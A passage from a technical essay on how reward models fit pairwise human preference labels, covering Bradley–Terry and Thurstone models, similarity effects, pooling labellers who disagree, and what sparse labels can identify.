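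The ratings do not measure preference strength alone. Twelve people rated an extra pound at long odds as very much better, which is odd, and Butler and colleagues suspect that some participants used the slider to show how confident they were that they had chosen correctly.

Another part of the experiment avoids this problem because it does not depend on how far people moved the slider. Butler and colleagues sometimes lined up the two lotteries' winning numbers on the screen, which made the better lottery obvious, and sometimes put them at opposite ends. Participants picked the worse lottery in 27 of 1,104 choices when the numbers were lined up and in 133 of 1,104 when they were not. The gap between the lotteries, in pooled log-odds, fell from 3.7 to 2.0. The prizes and probabilities were the same in both displays, so the change in reliability came from how easy the lotteries were to compare.

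### Paris, Paris plus a dollar, and Rome

Differences in how easily people can compare items can also produce choices that no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits. In a well-known example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, a traveller cannot decide between trips to Paris and Rome. The traveller would certainly choose Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone, but adding the dollar does not settle the choice between Paris and Rome. According to He and Natenzon's *Moderate Utility*, the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen gave an early version with bundles of goods in 1958, and the statistician L. J. Savage described a child who hesitates between a pony and a bicycle, and still hesitates when the same bicycle comes with a bell.

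The table below gives numbers for the example. The last column shows the choice probabilities from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, assuming each pair is compared equally often.

| Comparison | Traveller's choices | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris plus a dollar over Paris | 99% | 82% |
| Paris over Rome | 50% | 33% |
| Paris plus a dollar over Rome | 51% | 68% |

Every fitted probability is wrong by about 17 percentage points. The first two choice rates imply odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 1, so under the multiplication condition Paris plus a dollar should beat Rome at 99 to 1, but the traveller's actual odds are almost even. The fitted value of the dollar is a compromise, too small to match the choices against Paris and too large to match the choices against Rome.

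A different link function would not help. Since the traveller chooses Paris and Rome equally often, any model based on score gaps must give them the same score. Paris plus a dollar then scores higher than both by the same amount, so the model must predict that the traveller will choose it over Paris as often as over Rome.

The example also rules out models that do not subtract scores. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, consider every model in which an item is more likely to win if its own score is higher and its opponent's is lower. All such models, including Thurstone's Case V, imply strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. In the example, Paris is at least as good as Rome, so Paris plus a dollar should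 beat Rome at least 99% of the time.

People often violate this condition. Rieskamp and colleagues report violations in 25% of triplets in a study of monetary gambles, 26% when the prizes were cigarettes, and 46% when people chose which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. Some of these violations must be due to chance, because observed proportions vary around the true probabilities. Other experiments show violations more directly.

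In an experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, which He and Natenzon describe, 21 students at the California Institute of Technology chose between lotteries. For each student, the experimenters adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one until the student chose them about equally often. They then added a third lottery that was slightly better than the safe one in every respect. Students chose it over the safe lottery 95% of the time but over the risky one only 78% of the time. When the third lottery was instead slightly worse than the safe one, they chose the safe lottery over it 96% of the time and the risky one over it 67% of the time. Real choices between gambles thus follow the same pattern as the example of the two trips and the dollar, though less starkly.

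Tversky and Russo studied choices between rectangles, where the true difference in area is known. They showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape and 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Bradley–Terry scores fitted separately to those two pairs would give gaps of 1.7 and 0.7 for the same difference in area.

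### Making room for similarity

Thurstone's full law can account for the two trips because it includes a correlation between the two items' fluctuations. A traveller who feels drawn to Paris today likes both Paris trips more, so that feeling cancels out when the traveller compares them. In an example where every dispersion is 1, Paris and Rome are at 0 and Paris plus a dollar is at 0.05. If the traveller's feelings about Paris and Rome are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the momentary difference is 1.41, and the traveller chooses Paris plus a dollar over Rome 51% of the time. If the two Paris trips have a correlation of 0.9998, the standard deviation of the difference between them is only 0.02, and the traveller chooses the one with the extra dollar 99% of the time.

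Unequal dispersions could also explain the choices among these three trips, if impressions of Rome fluctuated far more than impressions of Paris. That explanation fails when Rome plus a dollar is added, because the traveller would reliably prefer it to plain Rome but still hesitate between it and Paris. Similarity is a property of a pair of trips, so no property of a single trip can account for it.

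The moderate utility model generalises this idea. The psychologist Henry Halff proposed it in 1976:

P(A chosen over B) = F([u(A) − u(B)] / d(A, B)).

Here u is utility, F is an increasing link function with F(−x) = 1 − F(x), and d(A, B) is the distance between the items, which is larger when they are harder to compare. The distance d(A, C) is never greater than d(A, B) + d(B, C). Thurstone's law is a special case, in which d is the standard deviation of the momentary difference.

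Nested logit, introduced by the economist Daniel McFadden, is another special case, and it changes the Bradley–Terry model very little. It keeps the logistic curve but sorts items into groups and divides the utility gap by a number below 1 when both items come from the same group. If the dollar adds 0.05 to utility and the divisor for the Paris trips is 0.011, the model gives a 99% chance of choosing Paris with the dollar over Paris without it, and a 51% chance of choosing Paris with the dollar over Rome.

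Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon proved that choices among a finite set of items fit the moderate utility model if and only if they are moderately transitive. This means that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C more often than the smaller of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C more than 60% of the time. Choices that fit the model follow this rule because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, while the distance between A and C is at most the sum of the corresponding distances. The ratio of utility gap to distance for A and C therefore cannot be lower than both of the other two ratios.

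The choices between the trips pass this test, since 51% is more than 50%. So do the rectangle data and both lottery comparisons. However, the model can't fit every pattern of choices. With five items and no tied choice probabilities, fewer than one in 17 of the orderings that are consistent with a single ranking of the items are also moderately transitive. A population whose members rank the items differently can violate the condition, even if every member is perfectly consistent.

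### What the extra freedom costs

Each reply saves the idea of a stable utility behind the choices, but the choices then reveal much less about its spacing. Take the three answers used earlier to illustrate Case V, where B beats A 69% of the time, C beats B 84% of the time and C beats A 93% of the time. Keep the normal curve but let the distances vary. Write g for the step from B to C, with the step from A to B set to 1. Dividing each gap by its x gives the distances:

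d(A, B) = 1/0.496, d(B, C) = g/0.994, d(A, C) = (1 + g)/1.476.

These distances are possible as long as none is longer than the other two combined, which holds when g is between about 0.8 and 8.2. The ratio of the steps, which Case V fixed at about two, can therefore vary by a factor of ten. It is even uncertain which step is larger, because at the bottom of the range the pair with the 69% win rate has the larger utility gap. Thurstone's law allows essentially the same range if the dispersions are equal and the correlations are free.

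If the link function is also unknown, the choices do not determine the spacing of the utilities at all. To prove their theorem, He and Natenzon construct utilities for any moderately transitive choices by numbering the items in order from worst to best and choosing distances that fit the choices. Any other spacing works too, if the link function and distances are adjusted to match. For a finite set of items, the choices then determine only the order of the utilities and some comparisons between distances. For instance, the choices imply that the two Paris trips are closer to each other than Paris plus a dollar is to Rome. A developer who adopted this model in its general form would have an accurate account of how people choose, but only an ordinal scale of value.

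Stronger assumptions can restore the spacing. In *Random Choice and Differentiation*, He and Natenzon (2023) describe each item by a list of measurable attributes, as a buyer might describe cars by size and acceleration. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of the attributes and that distance is a generalised version of ordinary straight-line distance. Choice probabilities for all pairs then determine the attribute weights, the distances and the link function, once the analyst fixes three units of measurement. The hidden representation inside a reward model could supply the attributes, but someone would have to show that value is a weighted sum of them. That assumption provides much of the spacing because it makes equal steps along an attribute equally valuable.

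Oddly, the model also implies that people choose a small improvement as reliably as a large one of the same kind. Doubling an improvement in exactly the same attributes doubles both the utility gap and the distance between the items, so the ratio of gap to distance stays the same, and so does the choice probability. This resembles what Butler and colleagues found when one lottery was obviously better. It also means that the model estimates value mainly from pairs that involve a trade-off.

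He and Natenzon separate such trade-offs from differences in overall quality. Write v for the utility gap, in suitable units, and h for the part of the distance that comes from trade-offs. The formula becomes

P(A chosen over B) = F(v / √(v² + h²)).

When h is 1, raising v from 1 to 3 raises the ratio from 0.71 to 0.95. When h is 5, the same change raises it from 0.20 to 0.51. For any fixed positive h, the choice probability rises with the utility gap along an ordinary S-shaped curve. But two pairs with the same choice probability can have very different utility gaps if their trade-offs differ.

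### When choice frequencies do track preference strength

Baccelli and Mongin accept that choice frequencies are evidence from choice, but deny that they reveal preference differences. Their first reason, which they also give about gambles, is that the axioms for choice probabilities do not mention preference differences, so proving that a utility function exists cannot show that its gaps measure them. They add Savage's example of a child choosing among a pony, a plain bicycle and a fancy bicycle. If the probabilities represented utility differences, the fancy bicycle would be slightly better than the pony, and the pony slightly better than the plain bicycle. The fancy bicycle could then be only a little better than the plain one, yet the child picks it over the plain one without hesitation. They also find it strange to credit people with an ordering of preference differences when theories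 of random choice exist for people who have no settled preferences or who make errors in acting on them.

That last reason is the weakest. A labeller can have settled preferences of varying strength and still make mistakes, and may well make fewer when the preference is strong. The point about axioms is correct, but it leaves open whether reliability and preference strength go together. Savage's example shows that they don't always, and the experiments with lotteries and rectangles confirm it. Whether they do in a particular set of comparisons is an empirical question.

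For reliable choice to be good evidence of strong preference, the noise should be similar in size for all pairs, and mistakes should become rarer as more is at stake. A lottery experiment by Butler and colleagues shows how the second condition can hold while the first fails. Participants chose between a lottery and a sure amount, which varied. Against a 90% chance of £10, the share who preferred the sure amount fell from 70% at £8 to 16% at £4. Against a 25% chance of £40, it fell from 72% to 44%. Both shares fell as the sure amount did, but the same £4 cut lowered the log-odds by 2.5 in the first series and 1.2 in the second. One log-odds unit therefore corresponds to about £1.60 in the first series and £3.40 in the second. Part of the difference may come from people disagreeing more about lotteries with a low chance of winning.

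The noise can also change with the size of the difference. When participants rated the same pair twice, their ratings varied more for large improvements than for small ones, by an average of 1.04 steps on the scale versus 0.70 in one group and 0.89 versus 0.78 in the other. If the noise grows with the difference, a fixed link function will understate large differences. People also differ in how consistently they choose. In an experiment by the economist John Hey that Rieskamp and colleagues describe, 53 people made the same 100 choices between gambles in five sessions, and their rates of inconsistency ranged from 1% to 21%.

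Score gaps can be read most safely as preference strengths when the responses being compared are similar. If several summaries of one article differ only in how many of its main points they cover, labellers make the same kind of judgement each time, and a summary that misses four points should lose to a complete one more reliably than a summary that misses two. The inference is much less secure when a developer compares a gap between two poems with a gap between two answers about drug doses.

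Whether labellers make fewer mistakes when more is at stake also depends on how they work. A patient has a strong reason to check a dose, but a labeller who will never take the drug may give a wrong dose no more attention than a misplaced comma. A developer could test this by planting errors of known severity in otherwise identical answers and measuring how often labellers choose the faulty one. If labellers miss serious errors as often as trivial ones, how reliably they choose the better answer does not measure how much the errors matter.

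## Scores fitted to labellers who disagree

When labellers want different things, the score gap for a pair depends partly on how many labellers prefer each response. The Bradley–Terry gap is 2.20 if a single labeller chooses A over B 90% of the time, and also if 90% of labellers always choose A and the other 10% always choose B. In the second case, the gap is the same whether the majority strongly prefers A or barely cares.

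### How a headcount becomes a score gap

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A to B by 1 unit, 40% prefer B to A by 10 units, and nobody makes mistakes. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in A's favour. The average gap is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, which favours B. Taking this average assumes that a unit means the same thing for every labeller, which is hard to justify. The minority could prefer B by 1,000 units and the fitted gap would still be 0.41, because each labeller reports only which response is better.

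These labels would be more informative if each labeller were somewhat inconsistent. If each labeller followed the Bradley–Terry formula with their own gap, the majority would choose A only 73% of the time and the minority would almost never choose it. A would then win 43.9% of comparisons, and the fitted gap would be −0.25, which has the right sign but is far too small in magnitude.

The fitted gap can also be too small when no labeller prefers the other response. If half the labellers have a logistic gap of 4 in A's favour and the other half have a gap of 0, the first group chooses A 98.2% of the time and the second 50%, so the pooled choice probability is 0.741. The fitted gap is then 1.05, about half the average gap of 2. Doubling the first group's gap to 8 doubles the average but raises the fitted gap only to 1.10. The fitted gap cannot exceed 1.10 however large the first group's gap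 becomes, because the pooled probability cannot exceed 0.75 while the second group chooses A half the time.

With three responses, pooled labels may not fit the Bradley–Terry model even when every labeller follows its formula exactly. Suppose the first group puts B 4 points above A and C 4 points above B, while the second group is indifferent between all three. In the pooled labels, B beats A 74.1% of the time, C beats B equally often, and C beats A 75.0% of the time. The multiplication condition would require 89.1% for the last pair.

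Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a developer who fits the model anyway gets the model's closest approximation to the pooled choice probabilities. Closeness here means a low average Kullback–Leibler divergence between actual and predicted probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compare it. If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, the fit puts B 0.74 above A and C 0.74 above B. Adding C to the data therefore cuts B's lead over A from 1.05 to 0.74, although no labeller has changed their mind about A or B.

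Pukdee and colleagues also show that comparison data can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly without reflecting how strongly anyone prefers one response to another. This always happens when a developer draws each winner from a "good" generator and each loser independently from a "bad" one. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one.

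### Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when labels depend on "hidden context", the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. Hidden context is anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is. The proof assumes unlimited data in which all pairs appear equally often. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, so a response that wins more often on average must have a higher score.

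Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average utility if labellers' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, much as in Thurstone's Case V when a group supplies the judgements. The two orders can differ if a minority cares a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to give that information a low score, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the grant.

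A response that nobody likes much can also beat the responses that minorities strongly prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes three equally large groups who judge summaries by length.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
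| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest win rate, so it gets the highest fitted score. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation (DPO) also follows Borda count.

Like any average win rate, Borda count also depends on which responses developers show labellers. In another of their examples, two equally large groups give three responses average rewards of 4.5, 5 and 4. The pooled labellers choose the first response over the second 49.8% of the time, but they choose the first over the third 57% of the time and the second over the third only 52% of the time. Raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% therefore moves the first response ahead of the second. This effect persists even with unlimited data.

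To see how often this might happen with real disagreements, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated rewards for each political group from its answers. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136. They simulated the comparisons and chose the sampling changes to alter the ranking, so the figures show how sensitive the rankings can be, not how often reward models go wrong.

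Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst-case loss in average utility from pooling labels. They assume that every labeller's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each labeller's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with utility gaps multiplied by the same constant β. A higher β means more consistent choices. Suppose β = 10 and 31.6% of labellers value response A at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses against it 73% of the time, so the pooled labels split evenly on every pair. A's average utility is 0.32 and every other response's is 0.07, but the labels do not distinguish A from the others.

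If each labeller makes only one comparison, then for some populations no method can avoid falling short of the best average utility by a factor of

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 5 when β = 10. The worst case for RLHF is worse still. For large β the factor lies between roughly β and β²/4 when the policy is free to move, and it can grow exponentially with β when the policy must stay close to the reference model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats on average, achieves the lowest possible worst-case factor. Gölz and colleagues chose the populations to be as unfavourable as possible, so ordinary groups of labellers may lose much less.

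### The Sign Estimator

No general method can recover average utility from anonymous binary labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for labellers who never make mistakes, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous link function. A developer therefore needs an additional assumption or more informative data.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) adds the assumption that each labeller has their own utility for every response, plus random noise that has the same distribution for everyone. Any labeller whose utilities for two responses differ by 2 therefore chooses the one with the higher utility 88% of the time. The goal is to recover each response's average utility across all labellers.

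They first prove that the standard fit can get even the sign of an average gap wrong. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer A to B by 1 and 30% prefer B to A by 10. The average gap is −2.3, but A wins 51.2% of comparisons and the fitted gap is +0.05. If the minority's preference grows to 100, the average gap falls to −29.3 but the fitted gap barely changes.

They also describe how the standard fit favours labellers whose choices are closer to random. If each labeller's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are proportional to a weighted average of the labellers' weights. Each labeller counts in that average according to p(1 − p), averaged over pairs, where p is their probability of choosing one response over the other. This factor is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.02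 for someone who chooses the same response 98% of the time.

As a labeller's preferences grow stronger, the factor shrinks in proportion, so their influence levels off instead of vanishing. Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that the fit ignores the most confident labellers in the limit is therefore too strong. If one labeller's utility gaps have a standard deviation of 1 and another's 10, the second has about 1.9 times as much influence, whereas a true average would give them ten times as much.

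The Sign Estimator replaces the usual loss with a count of correct predictions. A label adds a point if the model gives the chosen response the higher score and subtracts one otherwise, regardless of how far apart the scores are. The best scores therefore agree with the majority on as many comparisons as possible. This gives the right order if, for each pair, labellers' gaps are spread symmetrically around the average gap. When the average is zero, every labeller with a gap of +3 is matched by one with a gap of −3, and their choice probabilities average 50%. Shifting everyone's gap upwards raises every choice probability, so a response wins more than half the time exactly when its average gap is positive.

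Suppose half the labellers give accuracy a weight of 2 and friendliness a weight of −1, while the other half give them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for friendliness. Under the normality condition above, the standard fit gives friendliness 23% as much weight as accuracy, because the second group chooses less consistently and so has more influence on the fit. With unlimited data, the Sign Estimator gives friendliness no weight.

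Symmetry is a strong condition, and the example with the 70% majority violates it. A wins 51.2% of those comparisons, so the Sign Estimator also ranks A higher. The method corrects distortions that arise when the standard fit combines many different comparisons, but a majority with weak preferences can still outweigh a minority with strong ones.

The method also recovers only part of the scale. If utility is a weighted sum of known features, it finds the relative weights, which determine the ratios between utility gaps but not their unit. Without that assumption, it finds only the order of the responses. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that two utility functions with the same order can lead to different policies when training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

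Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer either response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a utility function to each simulated person, treated these functions as the truth, and generated labels from them. The table compares the two methods on the original population and on one with much larger differences between people.

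| Population | Measure | Standard fit | Sign Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Angle from true average weights | 63.2° | 41.6° |
| Original | Pairs ranked differently from true average | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| More varied | Angle from true average weights | 74.4° | 49.7° |
| More varied | Pairs ranked differently from true average | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The improvement is encouraging because the simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. But an angle of 42° is still a large error, so the estimated weights are a poor guide to how far apart responses are, even where they rank most pairs correctly. We also don't know whether real labellers differ in the way these simulated people do.

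### What more informative labels add

Richer data can show why labellers disagree. When a pair splits evenly, every labeller might be choosing at random, half might firmly prefer each response, or everyone might consider the responses equally good and pick one arbitrarily because the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous binary labels cannot distinguish these cases. The distinction matters because a developer might average out random errors but offer different responses to people with lasting differences in taste.

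Asking labellers the same question twice helps separate lasting disagreement between them from inconsistency in each person's answers. In the earlier example, where half the labellers have a gap of 4 and half have a gap of 0, two different labellers disagree 38% of the time, but one labeller asked twice gives different answers 27% of the time. If everyone had the fitted gap of 1.05, both figures would be 38%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between these two rates measures lasting disagreement, and that giving labellers the option to abstain reveals how many choices were forced. Their proof requires the repeated answers to be independent, which they won't be if labellers remember what they said.

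Two labels from the same person can also improve the fit. Shirali and colleagues use them to estimate how much the gap varies between people, then correct the predicted choice probability for this. In the same example, applying σ to the average gap of 2 predicts that A wins 88.1% of the time. Their correction lowers this to 72.1%, closer to the true 74.1%.

Repeated labels on one pair do not show which other preferences occur together in the same person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that labels cannot reveal the different types of labeller in a population, or how common each type is, if each person makes only one binary comparison. Suppose half the labellers score a long, a medium and a short answer at 4, 0 and −4, and the other half score them at −4, 0 and 4. Every pair splits evenly, as it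 would if nobody cared about length.

Asking each person to pick the best of three answers separates the two populations. People who don't care about length pick the medium answer a third of the time, while the divided population picks it 1.8% of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use an existing theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three options per person can identify the whole distribution of types. The theorem assumes logistic choices, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, enough variation in those features, and no connection between a person's type and the options they see. Many varied binary labels from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features, and a typical reward model has thousands of features.

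Their experiment showed a modest benefit from training on choices among three options instead of two. They simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. For both opposite personalities, models trained on three-option choices predicted preferences with 58.4% accuracy, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% for models trained on binary choices. For the third, binary choices did slightly better, at 65.1% versus 63.4%. Models given each person's type reached between 71% and 77%, so identifying types in theory is easier than learning them from limited data.

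Siththaranjan and colleagues instead try to detect disagreement without collecting new labels. Their reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response, and one version uses the formula of Thurstone's Case III. They trained it on Anthropic data in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, without indicating which criterion each label reflected. They then tested it on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Ranking answers by the low end of their score distribution cut this to 13.4% for one version of the method, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The estimated spread can signal disagreement but does not measure it, because the pooled labels for one pair give only a single proportion, and the estimate therefore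 depends on the assumed form of the model and on similarities between prompts.

### A common unit for different people

Even a developer who knew every labeller's utility scale perfectly would need a way to match the scales' units before adding them together. If one labeller values A at 1 and B at 0, and another values A at 0 and B at 2, the totals favour B by 2 to 1. Multiplying the first labeller's utilities by 10 makes the totals favour A by 10 to 2. The rescaled utilities still represent the same choices, the same comparisons between differences and the same preferences among gambles, so the developer can't tell which version to use from any comparison that one labeller makes between responses.

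Differences in the zero point are harmless here, because adding a constant to one person's utilities raises every response's total equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, this holds only for averages and other weighted sums. For example, a rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller can select a different response if 100 is added to all of one labeller's rewards, even though the new rewards fit the labels equally well.

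In effect, the Bradley–Terry model measures each person's preferences in units of that person's own inconsistency, even though all its scores are log-odds. If two people prefer one response to another equally strongly, but one chooses it 73% of the time and the other 95%, their score gaps are 1 and 2.94. The more consistent person then counts almost three times as much in the average, perhaps only because they read more carefully. Aouad and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same amount of noise, and Gölz and colleagues by assuming a shared β and utilities between 0 and 1. Their theorems hold under those assumptions, but binary labels are not enough to confirm that the units match.

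Aouad and colleagues justify averaging with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. It assumes that individuals and society both rank gambles by expected utility, that society treats everyone symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. But the unit of each person's utilities is arbitrary, so society can treat people symmetrically only if their units have already been matched. Aouad and colleagues note that the theorem concerns utilities that govern choices between gambles, whereas reward-model labels record choices between definite responses.

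One could set each person's worst response to 0 and their best to 1. This gives everyone the same range, but assumes everyone has the same amount at stake. With only two responses to compare, a student who needs a Pell Grant and one who finds the information mildly boring would both have a gap of 1, and the response the majority prefers would again score higher.

Ratings on a shared scale do not provide a common unit either, because people use the numbers differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, individual raters' average scores on a 1-to-5 scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another did so in 81%. A one-point difference from the first rater may therefore mean more than a one-point difference from the second.

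People can still sensibly compare one another's interests. Anyone who knows what a Pell Grant is for can see that a student who might not otherwise be able to afford college has more at stake than one who finds a paragraph boring. That judgement depends on knowing the students' circumstances and on a view about how much each student's needs should count. Shirali and colleagues therefore treat how to combine people's rewards as a social and policy question, and allow that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

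## What a reward model can recover from one label per pair

Thurstone's method needs many judgements of each pair, such as the 266 in the crime study. Preference datasets usually hold one label per pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) observe in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a response typically appears in only one comparison, whereas each chatbot in Chatbot Arena had appeared in over 26,000 on average. The number of labels needed to estimate N separate scores from random comparisons grows at least in proportion to N log N. For 80,000 responses, N log N is about 900,000, but a dataset that uses each response once has only 40,000 labels. Reward models can produce usable scores from so few labels only because they do not estimate each score separately.

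### A pair judged once

Suppose a labeller chose A over B once, and neither response appears anywhere else in the data. If A's score exceeds B's by g, the Bradley–Terry model gives this label a probability of σ(g). This probability rises towards 100% as g grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. If ten labellers had judged the pair and split nine to one, the best-fitting gap would be 2.20, because a larger gap would make the dissenting label too improbable.

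In practice, something other than the label keeps the gap finite, such as a penalty on large scores. If a developer subtracts (λ/2) × g² from the log-likelihood, the best gap g satisfies 1 − σ(g) = λg. That gap is 1.6 when λ is 0.1, 3.4 when λ is 0.01 and 5.2 when λ is 0.001. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.01 when refitting ratings for saved versions of language models. With this penalty, a version whose only result was one win over the reference version would score 3.4 log-odds points above it, or about 580 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

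Stopping the training has a similar effect. If the gap is the only number being trained and starts at 0, gradient descent might bring it to 2.2. Training ten times as long would bring it to 4.6, and a hundred times as long to 6.9. Sun and colleagues stop after three passes through the data without improvement, or after 30 passes at most.

Statisticians call a dataset separated if some available set of scores puts every chosen response above the rejected one in its pair. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, note that the strength of the penalty then largely determines the size of the estimates. Large datasets can be separated too. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model. A weighted sum of that many random features can usually fit about 8,000 labels perfectly, even if the labels are random too.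 Real labels depend partly on the features, so a perfect fit is possible for still larger datasets.

### How other comparisons limit a gap

For a fixed set of items, a finite best fit exists only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, the best fit gives all three the same score. If A beats C instead, A has no losses and its score grows without limit.

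Repeated judgements remove this problem, but they cannot determine the gap between two responses that no chain of comparisons connects. If labellers compare A only with B, and C only with D, the gap between A and C stays unknown however many labels they give. A long chain does determine the gap between its two ends, but imprecisely. Suppose ten responses of about equal quality form a chain, with 100 judgements of each neighbouring pair. The standard error of the gap between neighbours is 0.2, and that of the gap between the two ends is 0.6. Using all 900 judgements to compare the two ends directly would reduce the standard error of their gap to 0.07.

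A reward model connects responses by scoring them from shared features. Suppose each of 200 prompts has one response that cites a source and one that does not, and the responses are otherwise alike. Labellers judge each pair once and choose the sourced response in 160 of them. A model with a single weight for citing a source fits best when that weight is log(160/40) = 1.39. The model treats the 200 pairs as repetitions of one comparison, so it gives every pair a gap of 1.39 even though each pair was judged only once.

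The score gaps depend on which pairs the model treats as alike. Suppose 100 of the prompts are about medicine, where labellers chose the sourced response 95 times, and 100 are about cooking, where they chose it 65 times. A model with a separate weight for each subject gives gaps of 2.94 and 0.62. A model with enough features to tell all the prompts apart could fit every label, and its gaps would again grow without limit. The labels are the same in all three cases. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues point out in *ResponseRank* (2025) that, with binary labels alone, a reward model's estimates of preference strength come entirely from how it generalises between comparisons.

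Pukdee and colleagues use a quantity called connectivity to measure how well a dataset supports this generalisation. Two score functions that a model could learn may assign almost the same gaps to the training pairs but very different scores to new responses. Connectivity is the lowest possible ratio of their squared disagreement on training pairs to their squared disagreement on new responses, after removing each prompt's zero. The lower it is, the larger the possible error in the gaps. For a fixed set of items, connectivity depends on how well the comparisons link them together.

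They also computed it for four real datasets. They trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset, using a weighted sum of features from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Score margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
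| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has smaller margins than the two safety-related datasets above it, but it is more closely related to the test prompts, which may explain its higher accuracy. If the margins were log-odds, even a margin of 8.8 would mean that the winner is chosen more than 99.9% of the time, yet the best of these models agrees with 82% of the test labels. If all the margins were equal and matched that accuracy, they would be about 1.5. With thousands of features and only 10,000 pairs, the margins may depend more on the training settings than on the labels.

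Missing connections also affect methods without a separate reward model. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* attributes a flaw in DPO to the Bradley–Terry model not always having a unique best fit. Several solutions can therefore minimise the DPO loss, but only one of them has the required linear relationship with the true reward.

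### Separate zeros and a shared unit

Labels that compare only responses to the same prompt do not determine where zero falls on each prompt's scale, and shared features do not determine it either. A feature such as "this prompt is about tax" has the same value for both responses, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the labels do not constrain its weight. A score of 3 for a recipe and 2 for a piece of tax advice therefore does not show that the recipe is the better answer.

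*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of document search, fits Bradley–Terry scores to the documents found for each query, then tests whether the scores mean the same thing across queries. On one collection, applying σ directly to the raw scores gave probabilities that differed from the observed rates by an average of 33 percentage points. Calibrating the scores across queries brought them closer to human grades on every collection.

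Labels that compare responses to different prompts could give the scores for those prompts a common zero. Sun and colleagues found that reward models trained on such labels picked better responses than models trained on same-prompt labels, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar. But the labels came from an existing reward model, and if that model was trained on same-prompt comparisons, they would partly reflect its arbitrary zeros. Human labellers would need to know what makes a recipe better than tax advice, perhaps that it answers its own prompt better.

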